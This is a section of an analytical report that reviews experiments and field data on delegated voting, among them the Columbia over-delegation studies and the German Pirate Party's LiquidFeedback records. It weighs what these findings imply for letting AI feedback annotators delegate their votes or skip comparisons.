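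### Who delegated, and to whom

Participants delegated in 505 of the 1,096 cases (46%, although the paper gives 47%). The rate varied widely by topic, with 22% delegating the task on flags and 80% delegating the one on basketball predictions.

Less competent people delegated more. The fitted curve is

*q*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.39 − 2.24*x*))

so someone with a competence of 0.4 delegates about 62% of the time, and someone with 0.9 about 35%. (The paper prints the 1.39 with a minus sign, but that would imply a delegation rate of about 5%, so it is probably a misprint.) The overall trend is highly significant. In Revel's analysis of individual tasks it is clear only for idioms, and for a few tasks the estimate points the other way, though never significantly. The single-topic samples are small, so this doesn't mean that the trend is absent.

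People were only slightly more likely to delegate to someone more competent. The rank correlation between a person's competence and their tendency to attract delegations was 0.17, where 0 would mean that competence made no difference and 1 would mean that more competent people always attracted more delegations. The result is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00002).

To make the estimate, the team sorted participants into four bands by their competence on each task:

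| Average competence in the band | Share of participants | Share of delegations received |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 16% | 16% |
| 60% | 32% | 21% |
| 75% | 35% | 32% |
| 88% | 17% | 31% |

The best band received almost twice its proportional share of delegations. The worst band received its full share, so delegators were better at finding the strongest people than at avoiding the weakest. This comparison pools all the topics, and hard topics may have had both more delegation and more weak performers. Still, the assumption that people delegate only upwards is false, since participants in the best band sent 64% of their delegations to people in lower bands.

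Success also varied by topic. The link between competence and being chosen was positive and significant for landmarks, film music and idioms, which all six groups did. In the largest group it was even stronger for composers and for predicting which party would win most of a US state's seats in Congress. But it was negative for seven of the 15 tasks, including flags, constellations and all the tasks that included tennis predictions. Only one of the seven negative links, for guessing when famous buildings were completed, was significant, and one significant result among 15 tests could easily be chance. Perhaps people learn in ordinary conversation who knows films or music, but rarely who knows when a building was completed. Annotators might also know which colleague is a nurse but not who can spot a subtle error in a proof.

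The team found only four delegation cycles, all between pairs of people who had delegated to each other, and treated everyone in them as voting directly. This is more lenient than the rule in the theory, but with so few cycles it can hardly have changed the results.

Berinsky and colleagues found no evidence of concentrated power in 31 of the 32 graphs. Among those who voted directly, 15% received one delegation, 6% received two, and about 5% received five or more.

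The exception was a tennis task at one of the conferences. One person in a group of 36 received 28 delegations, only 11 of them directly, and so cast 29 of the 36 votes. The effective number of voters was at most about 1.5. A limit on direct delegations would have missed the other 17, which arrived through other people. Revel also describes severe concentration in the landmarks task at one of the company workshops, and notes that a handful of people could form a majority in several other graphs.

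These data come from groups of 14 to 50 people and can't show whether the largest weight grows more slowly than the group, so the lemma's first condition remains untested. There is more support for its second condition, since delegation raised average competence by 3 percentage points (standard error 0.6).

### Was the group right more often?

The introduction to the 2025 paper describes delegated voting as "overall more likely to pinpoint the truth", but the paper leaves the comparison with direct voting to an online appendix. Revel reports that, across groups and tasks in the same six experiments, the share of questions answered correctly was about 3 percentage points higher with delegated voting than with direct voting (standard error 2.5 points, *p* = 0.23). The difference is not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain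 of about 8. Revel concludes that any advantage from delegation is small.

A significant rise in average competence can easily come with an uncertain gain in accuracy, because delegation also reduces the number of judges. Judging by the four bands, participants' average competence was about 67%. A majority vote of 27 such people would be right 96.7% of the time if their errors were independent. If delegation left 15 of them with equal weights and raised average competence to 70%, the group would be right 95.0% of the time. The 15 would need to average about 72% to match the original 27. In a small group, then, a 3-point gain in competence may not make up for the lost judges. The lemma avoids this problem only because it concerns groups so large that a fixed rise in competence matters more than the lost votes.

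These figures are illustrative, since participants' errors were surely not independent and real weights were unequal. The experimental comparison uses people's actual answers, so it does not depend on their errors being independent.

The design depends on delegators having tried equally hard when they answered later. Some may have been tired, or bored by a topic they had already chosen to avoid. If so, their answers would make direct voting look worse than it is and delegators look less competent than they were. The team compared how much time participants spent with how often they had delegated, and considered the design sound.

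### Would annotators behave the same way?

The experiments resemble an annotation project in which people name their delegates in advance. The results do not cover annotators who read a comparison first and delegate only when they are stuck. Those annotators would know more about their own limits, and might delegate less often and more sensibly.

A bigger difference is that the participants were classmates, colleagues or people at the same event, whereas annotators hired through an outside platform may never meet. If annotators don't know each other, φ could be nearly flat, as in the confidence-based model, and any benefit would have to come from weak judges knowing that they are weak. A developer could instead publish information about annotators' skills. In *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, Campbell, Casella and colleagues (2022) studied strangers who knew which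 members of their group were the experts, and warn that people should delegate sparingly even then.

The participants had no financial reason to vote or delegate well. In the first stage, delegating let them skip eight questions, so some of the 505 delegations may reflect impatience more than doubt about their own knowledge. Pay could increase or decrease delegation. Annotators would have a reason to delegate too much if they earned the same fee whether they judged or delegated, and a reason to guess if they earned nothing for a delegated comparison. Berinsky and colleagues suggest experiments with monetary incentives as a next step.

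The theory also assumes that voters err independently, which its authors call unrealistic, and that people choose their delegates independently of one another. On many delegation platforms anyone can see the whole delegation graph, so a newcomer can copy the majority. An AI developer could hide the graph from annotators, but they would then find it harder to check where their votes went.

Every question in the experiments had a correct answer, and most were general-knowledge questions on which the average participant did better than chance. The experiments are therefore a fair model for checking a date or a drug dose in an AI answer. They are a poorer guide to specialist questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, and they don't apply to judgments of tone, which have no single correct answer.

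## The Columbia experiments on delegating too much

In the six experiments among acquaintances, people had to work out whom to trust. A team of economists, most of them at Columbia University, instead told participants who the experts were. Participants then delegated so often that their groups probably did worse than they would have by voting directly.

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report two experiments and a theorem in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, a revision of the 2022 paper *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*. They compare direct voting with delegation and with voting that allows abstention, which is the "direct democracy" of the title.

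### Some delegation always helps

The theorem concerns a group of any finite size that wants to find which of two answers is correct. Everyone knows who the experts are, and all experts have the same competence. There are at least two non-experts, and each knows their own competence, which lies between one half and the experts' level. A delegated vote goes to an expert chosen at random.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody can get a better result by changing only their own choice. Mooers and colleagues prove that every such group has at least one equilibrium with delegation that is more accurate than direct voting. But in some groups, every equilibrium in which people sometimes abstain is less accurate than direct voting.

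In the proof, if nobody delegates, a non-expert who is barely better than a coin toss can help the group by giving their vote to an expert, so universal voting is not an equilibrium. Because everyone wants the same thing, the best available set of choices must be an equilibrium, or somebody could improve on it. The best choices must therefore include some delegation. This argument can fail for abstention. If one such non-expert in an odd-sized group abstains, the others may tie, and a coin toss then breaks the tie about as well as the non-expert's vote would have. Universal voting can therefore be an equilibrium, and sometimes it is the best one.

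### Why it must be rare

*Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes* (Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues, 2023) takes an example from an earlier version of the Columbia team's paper. The voters are an expert with a competence of 0.7 and two non-experts with competences anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. A non-expert's choice to delegate changes the result only when the other non-expert votes and both non-experts disagree with the expert. The non-expert should therefore compare the expert with two non-experts who agree, and the two are often more likely to be right. In equilibrium, non-experts delegate only if their competence is below 0.572, so someone with a competence of 0.6 should vote even though the expert is more competent.

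Dhillon and colleagues also work out how many votes a single expert should hold when all the non-experts are equally competent. If the expert's competence is *r* and everyone else's is *q*, the number is

ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) / ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

rounded down, and never more than a bare majority. This is the ratio of the two weights under the weighted-majority rule, and it does not depend on the size of the group. For competences of 0.7 and 0.6 it is about 2.1, so exactly one person should delegate, whether the group has nine members or 901. The table shows what happens in a group of nine if more people do.

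| Delegations in a group with one expert (0.7) and eight others (0.6) | Group is right |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7% |
| One person delegates to the expert | 75.9% |
| Two people delegate to the expert | 74.1% |
| Two delegate to the expert, and the other six form pairs in which one delegates to the other | 72.0% |
| All eight delegate to the expert | 70.0% |

The best possible gain is 0.2 percentage points, when only one non-expert delegates. If a second also delegates, the gain becomes a loss of 1.5 points. The eight non-experts are also interchangeable, so they have no obvious way to decide which of them should delegate.

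Groups can get stuck in a bad arrangement. Dhillon and colleagues show that the arrangement with pairs is an equilibrium. The expert has three votes, which would be too many if the others had one each but is reasonable when three of them have two. Even having everyone delegate to the same non-expert, which gives 60% accuracy, is an equilibrium, because no single person can then change the result.

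### The hidden prize

For their first experiment, Mooers and colleagues recruited 300 people, mainly students, who took part over Zoom. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and sent each participant a hint about the colour, along with the probability that the hint was correct. That probability was always 70% for experts and varied evenly between 50% and 70% for non-experts. Experts had to vote, while non-experts could vote or delegate in some sessions, and vote or abstain in others. After each of 40 rounds, participants learned where the prize was and how the votes were divided.

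The groups had either five members, including one expert, or 15 members, including three experts. The next table shows each rule's theoretical accuracy in its best equilibrium and, in brackets, the share of non-experts who should delegate or abstain.

| Group | Direct voting | Delegation | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 71.7% | 73.1% (22%) | 72.4% (40%) |
| 15 people, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.3% (16%) | 84.9% (40%) |

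Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have, but abstained about the right amount. They delegated less when their hints were better. But even non-experts whose hints were at least 65% reliable, almost as good as an expert's, delegated 37% of the time in groups of five and 27% in groups of 15. With hints that good, only 9% and 13% abstained, respectively.

The team ran the experiment in two versions. In one, they simulated how delegators would have voted. In the other, the computer sometimes required everyone to vote, including delegators. The two versions and two group sizes give four comparisons between delegation and direct voting. Delegation did worse in three of them, while abstention did as well as direct voting or slightly better in all four. None of these differences is statistically significant, partly because delegation and direct voting gave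 the same answer more than 70% of the time.

The team used bootstrapping, which estimates how much a result could vary by resampling the people who produced it. They reran the whole experiment 100,000 times by drawing participants at random, with repeats, and combining their recorded choices into new groups. On the decisions where the two rules disagreed, direct voting was right more often than delegation in 70% of the reruns for groups of five and in 67% for groups of 15.

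The paper's introduction overstates this result by saying that direct voting is correct more than two-thirds of the time when the rules disagree. The percentages are the share of reruns in which direct voting did better, by any margin. For groups of five, the most likely outcome was that direct voting was right in 54% of the disagreements and delegation in 46%. The rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, so delegation lowered these groups' overall accuracy by roughly two percentage points.

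Resampling also adds no information to the original data. Winning 70% of reruns is weak evidence. For groups of five, the figure was 85% in one version of the experiment and only 55% in the other. The first experiment therefore shows clearly that people delegate too much, but only suggests that this makes their groups less accurate.

### The moving dots

People rarely know the exact probability that they are right, and giving participants these probabilities might have encouraged them to delegate whenever the expert's was higher. The second experiment avoided this by using a perception test. Participants watched 300 dots for one second. A small fraction of the dots, 5% or 3% depending on the group, moved together to the left or right, while the rest moved at random. Participants said which way they thought the dots were going, then chose to vote on the group's answer or delegate. In other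 groups, they could abstain instead of delegating.

The team recruited 550 people online and put them in groups of 5, 15 or 125. Each person did 120 training tasks and then 120 tasks with a group decision. The experts were the 20% of each group who had done best over the previous 40 tasks. Participants earned money both for their own correct answers and for the group's, so they had a reason to delegate well.

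The regressions in the paper imply that participants delegated about half the time, over 20 percentage points more often than they abstained. Direct voting was the most accurate rule at every group size, with abstention close behind. The bootstrap results were also clearer than in the first experiment:

| Experiment | Group size | Reruns in which direct voting beat delegation | Reruns in which direct voting beat abstention |
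|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prize | 5 | 70% | 44% |
| Hidden prize | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Moving dots | 5 | 87% | 58% |
| Moving dots | 15 | 97% | 69% |
| Moving dots | 125 | 95% | 48% |

The figures for 125 people come from only one group under each rule. But delegation did worse than direct voting in both experiments and at every group size, so chance is a less plausible explanation. The margins were small. In groups of five, the most likely split of the disagreements was again 54% to 46% in favor of direct voting.

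Participants also overestimated the experts. On the easier version of the task, they put their own accuracy at 58%, close to the true 59%, but they put the experts' accuracy at 71% when it was 63%. Scoring in the top fifth over 40 tasks takes some luck as well as skill, and the luck does not carry over to later tasks. An AI developer who picked expert annotators by their scores on a short test would probably overestimate them in the same way.

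The real experts were only about five percentage points more accurate than the other participants, who averaged 58%. If all the others had been equally competent, the formula for a single expert would have given that expert 1.6 votes, which rounds down to one, so nobody should have delegated. But their abilities varied widely, and 9% of participants did worse than chance over all 120 tasks. Those people should have left the decision to others, but participants' accuracy hardly predicted whether they delegated.

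### Why people delegate too much

Mooers and colleagues consider several explanations. People may see abstaining as cowardly but delegating to an expert as responsible. That would predict too little abstention, however, and in the first experiment people abstained about the right amount. Participants might also have delegated to give the experts more power because they worried that too many ill-informed people were voting. If so, they should have delegated less after learning that many others had delegated in the previous round, but the team found little sign of this. Participants' high opinion of the experts does not explain the gap between delegation and abstention either, because delegation remained much more common among people with similar beliefs.

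Mooers and colleagues favour the explanation that people compare themselves with the expert and forget about everyone else. Delegating to the better of two people would always be right if only those two were involved, but it becomes a mistake when others are also voting or delegating to the same expert. Someone considering abstaining is more likely to ask who will vote in their place, and so to think about the rest of the group. People may also fail to notice how much information the group loses when one person casts many votes. The team presents both ideas as conjectures, but the frequent delegation by people with very good hints fits them well.

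Annotators would probably make the same mistake. An annotator with a chemistry question would see that a colleague was better qualified, but usually not how many others had already delegated to that colleague. Showing them the number might not be enough, since participants in the first experiment saw it after each round and largely ignored it.

### Skipping a question instead

The simplest alternative is to let annotators abstain with a "skip" button. Everyone else's vote would still count once. A skip should not go into the preference data as a tie, because a tie would train the reward model to give both responses the same score.

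Someone whose judgement is only slightly better than chance can do better by leaving the decision to people who know more. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, explains why, using the swing voter's curse. If the other voters are more likely to be right than wrong, a single vote is most likely to change the result when that vote is mistaken.

Skipping also doesn't require people to know who the experts are, an advantage that the experiments' comparison of delegation and abstention does not show. In the earlier group of nine, with three experts at 0.8 and six others at 0.55, the three experts decide with one vote each if all six others skip. This is as accurate as if the six had divided their votes evenly among the experts. But if the six all delegate to one expert, that expert decides alone and the group does worse. To skip, the six only have to recognise that they know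 little, which is easier than also finding the right delegates and spreading their votes among them.

Mistakes also do less harm with abstention than with delegation. Mooers and colleagues calculated what would happen if all non-experts were too willing, or too reluctant, to give up their votes. In groups of 15, the range of behaviour that improves on direct voting is twice as wide for abstention as for delegation. The largest possible loss from delegation in groups of this size is more than six times the largest possible gain.

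One expert could still dominate even if annotators had no option to delegate. In *Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks* (2016), Buechel and Mechtenberg study experts who give honest voting advice to uninformed people. If one expert has a larger audience than the others, that expert's mistakes can get too much weight, even though everyone casts their own vote. A developer who wanted independent judgements would also have to stop annotators from reading an expert's opinion before they decided.

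### What delegation can add to skipping

When some people abstain, an expert who votes still has only one vote, like every other voter. Dhillon and colleagues study a system in which people can vote, abstain or delegate. They prove that its best equilibrium is at least as accurate as the best one when people can only vote or abstain, because nobody has to delegate if it doesn't help. According to Mooers and colleagues, a 2025 version of the paper also shows that delegation is certain to improve accuracy if voters' competences differ enough.

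One of Dhillon and colleagues' examples has four experts, with competences of 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and several people who are only guessing. If people can abstain but not delegate, the group does best when the guessers and the weakest expert abstain, and it is right 80.7% of the time. If one guesser instead delegates to the best expert, the other guessers abstain and all four experts vote, accuracy rises to 82.1%, the highest that any way of combining the experts' judgements can achieve.

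Delegation can also counteract people who ignore the question. Suppose one of three annotators always clicks on the first response without reading it, and each of the other two either knows the answer or has no idea. If only one of them knows and the other skips, the vote ties whenever the careless annotator is wrong, which is half the time. Half of those ties are resolved correctly, so the group is right 75% of the time. If the one who doesn't know delegates to the one who does, the one who knows has two votes and always wins. Dhillon and colleagues use a similar example to show that delegation can achieve things that no system with equal, non-transferable votes can.

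These results describe what people could achieve if they coordinated well. The Columbia experiments never offered delegation and abstention together, so they do not show whether people would use both sensibly. Participants delegated readily, so many annotators might delegate when they should skip.

### Would annotators do better?

The experiments favored delegation in some ways. The experimenters identified the experts, who were better on average, and random assignment spread the delegated votes among them. Annotators who chose their own delegates would sometimes choose badly, and many might choose the same person. However, the participants were strangers, so the experiments could not measure the value of what colleagues might know about one another, such as that one expert is especially good on drug interactions.

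The experiments also assumed that people's errors were independent, that information was free and that everyone wanted the same outcome. Mooers and colleagues relaxed these assumptions one at a time in a three-voter example. None of the changes made delegation consistently better than abstention.

The most important limit is probably that the experts were only slightly more accurate than the other voters. In the first experiment, experts were right 70% of the time and the others 60% on average, so even perfect delegation could have raised the group's accuracy by only about one percentage point. If the expert in a group of five were right 90% of the time instead, direct voting would be right about 79% of the time, and the group would gain 11 points even if everyone delegated to the expert.

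According to Dhillon and colleagues, over-delegation is harmless if one person deserves more weight under the weighted-majority rule than everyone else combined. Delegating to that person is then right whatever the others do, so nobody has to coordinate. An expert who is right 90% of the time outweighs ten people who are each right 55% of the time, but an expert who is right 70% of the time outweighs only two people who are each right 60% of the time. A developer could therefore allow delegation on specialist topics where most annotators are close to guessing, and offer only a skip button on other topics.

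## The German Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback platform, 2010 to 2013

Members of the German Pirate Party used delegated voting for more than three years to work out what their party should stand for. They chose their own delegates, could see whom everyone else had chosen, and often cared about the results. In the Columbia experiments, by contrast, strangers voted on hidden prizes and moving dots for small payments. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analyses the complete record of the party's LiquidFeedback platform, then the largest of its kind.

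### How the software worked

The party began in 2006 as a campaign for internet freedom, and every member could vote at its conventions. That became hard to manage when membership grew tenfold in 2009. In *Is Liquid Democracy Compatible with Representative Democracy?*, Deseriis (2022), who interviewed several of the people involved, writes that LiquidFeedback seemed to offer a way for thousands of people to take part without giving up their say.

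Jan Behrens, Axel Kistner, Andreas Nitsche and Björn Swierczek wrote LiquidFeedback in 2009. The party's Berlin branch adopted it in January 2010 and the national party that August, according to LiquidFeedback's own history.

A member could post a proposal, called an initiative, and anyone who disliked it could post a competing one. The software grouped competing initiatives into an issue. For example, one member might propose subsidies for wind turbines to reduce carbon emissions, and another might propose subsidies for solar fields. Each issue belonged to one of 22 subject areas.

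Issues went through four stages. An initiative first had to attract enough supporters to be admitted. Members then suggested amendments, which the initiative's author could accept or refuse. In the third stage, nobody could change the text, and the initiative had to pass a second support threshold. Finally, members voted, and an initiative typically needed two-thirds approval.

Members could delegate their votes on everything, on one subject area, or on one issue, and the most specific delegation applied. For example, a member might have a general delegate but choose a biologist for environmental policy and an engineer for a single issue about wind turbines. Delegates could pass votes on to other delegates, and members could see all votes and delegations.

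Voting directly on an issue automatically suspended a member's delegation for that issue only, whereas recalling the delegation ended it. Delegations counted at every stage, so a delegate with many votes could help an initiative qualify for a vote as well as win one.

### The professor and the dispute over super-voters

The most powerful delegate was Martin Haase, a professor of linguistics at the University of Bamberg. He held about 150 delegations at a time when only 673 of the 3,600 registered members had ever delegated to anyone. Haase never held party office, but he introduced or supported dozens of initiatives that party conventions then approved, sometimes against the wishes of the chairman or the board. *Der Spiegel* reported that his "vote was like a decree", a phrase quoted in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018).

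Other members also had a lot of power. The five leading delegates cast about a third of all votes in 2010, according to Deseriis. The following year, fewer members voted directly, and super-voters cast up to half of all votes. If five people hold a third of the votes on a question, the effective number of voters cannot exceed 45, however many others take part. If they hold half, it cannot exceed 20.

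Gölz and colleagues warn that super-voters are obvious targets for bribery and may find it easier to make private deals with each other than to persuade a broad majority in public. Delegators can withdraw their votes once they notice, but the damage may already be done. Haase twice lost a significant number of delegations after unpopular decisions, which suggests that withdrawal was a real threat.

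The people Deseriis interviewed agreed that motions drafted in LiquidFeedback were better on average than other motions. This is the closest thing to evidence about the quality of the party's decisions, but it is weak. The interviewees had been closely involved with the party or the platform, and the motions may have been better because many people helped draft them, not because of delegation.

Members also argued about privacy. Public votes let delegators check on their delegates, but they also created a database of members' political opinions. As a compromise, members could use pseudonyms. In September 2012, the software's four developers distanced themselves from the party's use of it. They objected to procedures that seemed democratic but that participants could not check for themselves. *LiquidFeedback verfehlt Demokratietest* (Eisel, 2012), a critical commentary, quotes their statement.

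The decisive argument was about whether the platform's results, which had only been recommendations to the party convention, should become binding. The Berlin branch wanted to replace the convention with a permanent online assembly, but most of the national board refused to use the software, and the Bavarian branch feared that Berlin would take over the party. The Bavarians blocked the proposal at a convention in May 2013. According to openDemocracy, supporters never won the two-thirds majority needed to change the party's statute. The party failed to enter the federal parliament in the 2013 election and soon faded from national politics.

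Activity on the platform had already fallen. Kling and colleagues say the debate about super-voters led many users to become inactive, but the timing makes this less certain. They count users as inactive after 180 days without logging in, and the number of active users dropped sharply 180 days after a party congress in 2011. These users had therefore last logged in at about the time of the congress, when the work of preparing motions for it ended and before the debate began. Deseriis also mentions data connecting the decline to the party's decision not to make the results binding, which may have caused members to lose interest.

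### How unequal the votes were

The record runs from August 2010 to November 2013. It contains 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 initiatives, which belonged to 3,565 issues. The average initiative received about 77 votes, so someone with 100 delegations could have outvoted everyone else on it if the others had only one vote each.

Most voters had no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. Kling and colleagues describe the voting weights with a power law, in which the number of voters with weight *w* is proportional to

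*w*<sup>−1.38</sup>

A weight of 10 is then about 24 times rarer than a weight of 1, and a weight of 100 is about 24 times rarer than a weight of 10. If weights followed the formula exactly, the few largest would make up most of the total.

Kling and colleagues also found that delegations became more unequally distributed over time. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same number of delegations and approaches 1 when one person receives them all. Early on, small groups of members often delegated to each other in different subject areas. Later, more delegations went to super-voters who did not delegate back.

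One would expect this if newcomers chose delegates who were already popular, but the data do not show why people chose their delegates. The positive results of Berinsky and colleagues do not cover such behaviour.

Delegates were at least active. The median member who received delegations voted 64 times, compared with 42 for members who had delegated at some point and 8 for all voters. Choosing an active delegate makes sense in politics, where the main purpose of delegating may be to have someone present, but an active delegate is not necessarily a good judge.

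Kling and colleagues also found that delegators had voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random voters. They conclude that shared political views were not the main reason for delegating.

But the 51% figure for random pairs is surprisingly low. On a typical initiative, with 75% approval, two random voters should agree 62.5% of the time. An average of 51% would require nearly every initiative to split voters almost evenly. The approval rates may include delegated votes that the agreement rates leave out, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the true figure was nearer 62%, members agreed with their future delegates no more often than with anyone else.

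### Deciding a vote and reversing it

A large voting weight matters only if it can change the result. Kling and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of power:

- **Potential power:** a voter has this in a given vote if the initiative would pass with their support and fail with their opposition.
- **Exercised power:** a voter has this if the result differs from what it would have been had they, and all the votes they carried, been absent.

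Suppose a delegate has 20 of the 100 votes cast and an initiative needs a two-thirds majority. The table shows four ways the other 80 votes might be divided.

| Other votes | Result without the delegate | If the delegate votes yes | If the delegate votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 yes, 40 no | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 50 yes, 30 no | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 55 yes, 25 no | Passes | Passes | Fails |
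| 70 yes, 10 no | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The delegate has potential power in the two middle rows. In the second row, they exercise it only by voting yes, and in the third only by voting no.

Potential power grew roughly in proportion to voting weight, but exercised power grew much more slowly. On average, powerful users reversed only about a third (0.34) of the results they could have. The most powerful tended to use their power less often, though this correlation was weak (−0.26). Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power wisely.

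That conclusion overstates the super-voters' restraint. Whenever a voter has potential power, exactly one of their two choices reverses the result, so someone who voted by tossing a coin would reverse half of these results. Super-voters reversed 34%, so they went along with the others more often than a coin-tosser would, but not often enough to suggest extreme restraint.

According to Deseriis, super-voters' support was also critical for getting initiatives admitted. Initiatives that were not admitted never reached a vote, so calculations based on final votes miss any power that super-voters used to block them.

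Kling and colleagues also removed all delegated votes and recalculated the results. The outcome stayed the same in 84.9% of cases, so delegation changed about 15% of outcomes. But this does not compare delegation with direct voting by the whole group, because delegators who had not voted themselves were left out of the recalculation. Nobody knows how they would have voted, whereas this is known in the experiments of Berinsky and colleagues.

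### Predicting power from voting weights

A power index uses voting weights to estimate how much power a delegate has before a vote takes place. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a voter would decide the result if everyone else voted yes or no by tossing a coin.

Suppose three people have 5, 4 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs more than half. The person with five votes decides the result unless both others vote no, so their index is 3/4. The other two each have an index of 1/4, because four votes change the result no more often than one does. In the earlier example of five annotators, when Chloe casts four votes, her index is 1 and David's is 0. Once Ben votes for himself, Ben, Chloe and David each have an index of 1/2, even though David has half as many votes as either of the others.

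The Shapley index assumes instead that everyone has the same probability of voting yes on a given proposal, and that this probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both indices underestimated the potential power of the party's super-voters. One reason is that members approved about 71% of initiatives on average, close to the two-thirds threshold, where one super-voter is most likely to decide the outcome.

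Kling and colleagues therefore adapted both indices to the approval rates they observed. The next table shows each version's error in predicting the average potential power of voters with different weights.

| Assumption about voters | Any approval rate equally likely | Observed approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Each voter has a separate probability of voting yes | 1.320 (Banzhaf) | 2.220 |
| All voters share the same probability on a proposal | 0.903 (Shapley) | 0.627 |

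Using realistic approval rates helped only when the index also assumed a shared probability of approval. This suggests that members' votes on an initiative tended to be correlated, as annotators' errors may be.

### Power is not accuracy

The party's record can't show whether delegation led to better decisions. Kling and colleagues could measure who had power, but they couldn't measure whether the votes were right, because an initiative on a topic like wind power has no correct answer to check the vote against.

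It may be reassuring in a political party that super-voters usually side with the majority, but in AI feedback a delegate who always agreed with the majority would add nothing. Experts are given more votes because they may be right when most people are wrong, and the extra votes help only if they sometimes reverse the result. We therefore can't tell whether a ratio of 0.34 is good or bad for accuracy without knowing which results the super-voters reversed.

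The same problem applies to what Kling and colleagues call the stabilising effect of delegation. New members approved about 80% of initiatives when they voted directly, but approval fell below 50% as they gained experience. If only experienced members had voted, few initiatives would have reached two-thirds approval. With delegated votes included, approval settled at about 70%. Kling and colleagues welcome this because it kept the party from getting stuck. But the data don't show whether experienced members had become better at spotting bad proposals, in which case delegation was overruling the best judges, or had merely become cynical, in which case it was correcting them.

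One finding is relevant to accuracy even though there are no correct answers to compare the votes with. Super-voters at first approved initiatives about as often as everyone else, but they became more likely to vote yes after receiving many delegations. In a statistical model fitted to the data, approval rises from 69% for someone with one vote to 76% for someone with 100. Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters felt social pressure not to defeat a proposal single-handedly when everyone could see who had done it.

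The theorems about delegation assume that a person judges equally well however many votes they hold. If receiving votes changes how people judge, an annotator's past accuracy may be a poor guide to their accuracy as a delegate. An AI developer could reduce the pressure on annotators by not telling them how many votes they held, but the annotators would then not know when a mistake would be especially harmful.

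### When delegators vote for themselves

A super-voter's weight can shrink when delegators vote directly. A super-voter's power also depends on how the delegations are arranged. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) adapts the Banzhaf index of voting power to include delegators, who have power because they can withhold the votes that pass through them. The paper compares two groups of four people in which one person holds all four votes and a proposal needs three. That person's index is 1/2 if the other three delegate to them directly, but 1/4 if the delegations form a chain, because three of the four votes then pass through a single delegator.

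Grossi and Nitsche (2026), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, first released in 2025, apply a similar idea to LiquidFeedback's suspension rule. They assume that each person votes directly with probability *p*, independently of everyone else. A vote that is *d* steps away from a delegate reaches them only if its owner and everyone in between choose not to vote, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>. The number of votes a delegate can expect to cast, if they vote, is therefore

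E = 1 + Σ(1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup>

where the sum covers everyone whose vote could reach them. If people vote directly half the time, ten direct delegators give an expected weight of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. Ten people in a chain give only about 2, because the nearest contributes 0.5 votes, the next 0.25, and so on. Without suspension, the weight would be 11 in both cases.

Grossi and Nitsche argue that passing on delegated votes limits power more than it concentrates it, and that direct delegations are the bigger concern. They warn that restricting delegation chains could backfire by encouraging people to delegate directly to prominent members.

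Nitsche co-founded LiquidFeedback and sits on the board of the association its developers set up to promote and study digital democracy, according to the Association for Interactive Democracy's profile *Andreas Nitsche*. His co-author, Davide Grossi, is an academic at the universities of Groningen and Amsterdam. Nitsche's lack of neutrality doesn't affect the formula, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to look closely at the assumptions behind their defence of the system.

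The most important assumption is how often people vote directly:

| Chance of voting directly | Expected weight with ten direct delegators | Expected weight with a chain of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 9 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Grossi and Nitsche use 50% as an illustration, but Pirate Party members seem to have voted far less often. The median member who had delegated at some point voted on 42 of 3,565 issues, or about 1%. Many had not been members for the whole period, so this understates how often they voted on the issues open to them. But even if only a tenth of the issues were open to them, the figure would be about 12%. At that rate, suspension would weaken long chains somewhat, but much less than in the 50% example.

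A delegate can also cast far more votes than the average suggests. With ten direct delegators who each vote half the time, a delegate casts six votes on average, but nine or more about 5% of the time. This would happen more often if delegators tended to skip the same issues. On an obscure question that few delegators vote on themselves, the delegate would cast nearly all of their votes. Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that participation varies with the importance of the decision, but their formula uses the same probability throughout.

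In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and four colleagues (2026) prove that expected weight is the same as Random Walk Decay centrality, an existing measure of importance in networks. A person's centrality is proportional to the probability of reaching them by starting at a random person in the delegation graph and following the arrows, with a fixed chance of stopping at each step.

PageRank, the better-known measure originally used to rank web pages, also counts repeat visits, which inflates the power of people in cycles. If two people delegate to each other and each votes half the time, each should expect to cast 1.5 votes when they do vote, because they cast their own vote and, half the time, the other's. PageRank gives each 2, because it counts votes that return to where they started. Grossi and colleagues also show that their measure is the only one that satisfies five conditions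 they consider reasonable. One of these is that people cannot change their own power by choosing a different delegate.

The new measure is quick to compute even for large networks, so a developer could use it to monitor which annotators are likely to accumulate votes. But it measures an annotator's expected weight, not their chance of changing a result, which also depends on the size of the group. A weight of 6 is enough to decide a majority vote among 11 people but has almost no effect among 10,000.

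The suspension rule would probably do little to limit super-voters in an annotation project, because each delegator would rarely vote directly. If three of 100 annotators were assigned to each comparison and everyone else's delegations still counted, each person would vote directly only 3% of the time, and even a long chain of delegations would pass on most of its votes.

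## Delegation inside Google and in blockchain organisations

Google employees used delegated voting mostly to choose snacks and logos, and few of them delegated. In blockchain organisations, votes often concern money and people delegate more, but many of their delegates do not vote. These settings do not measure accuracy directly, but they give evidence about how people use delegation when it is voluntary.

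### Google's three-year trial

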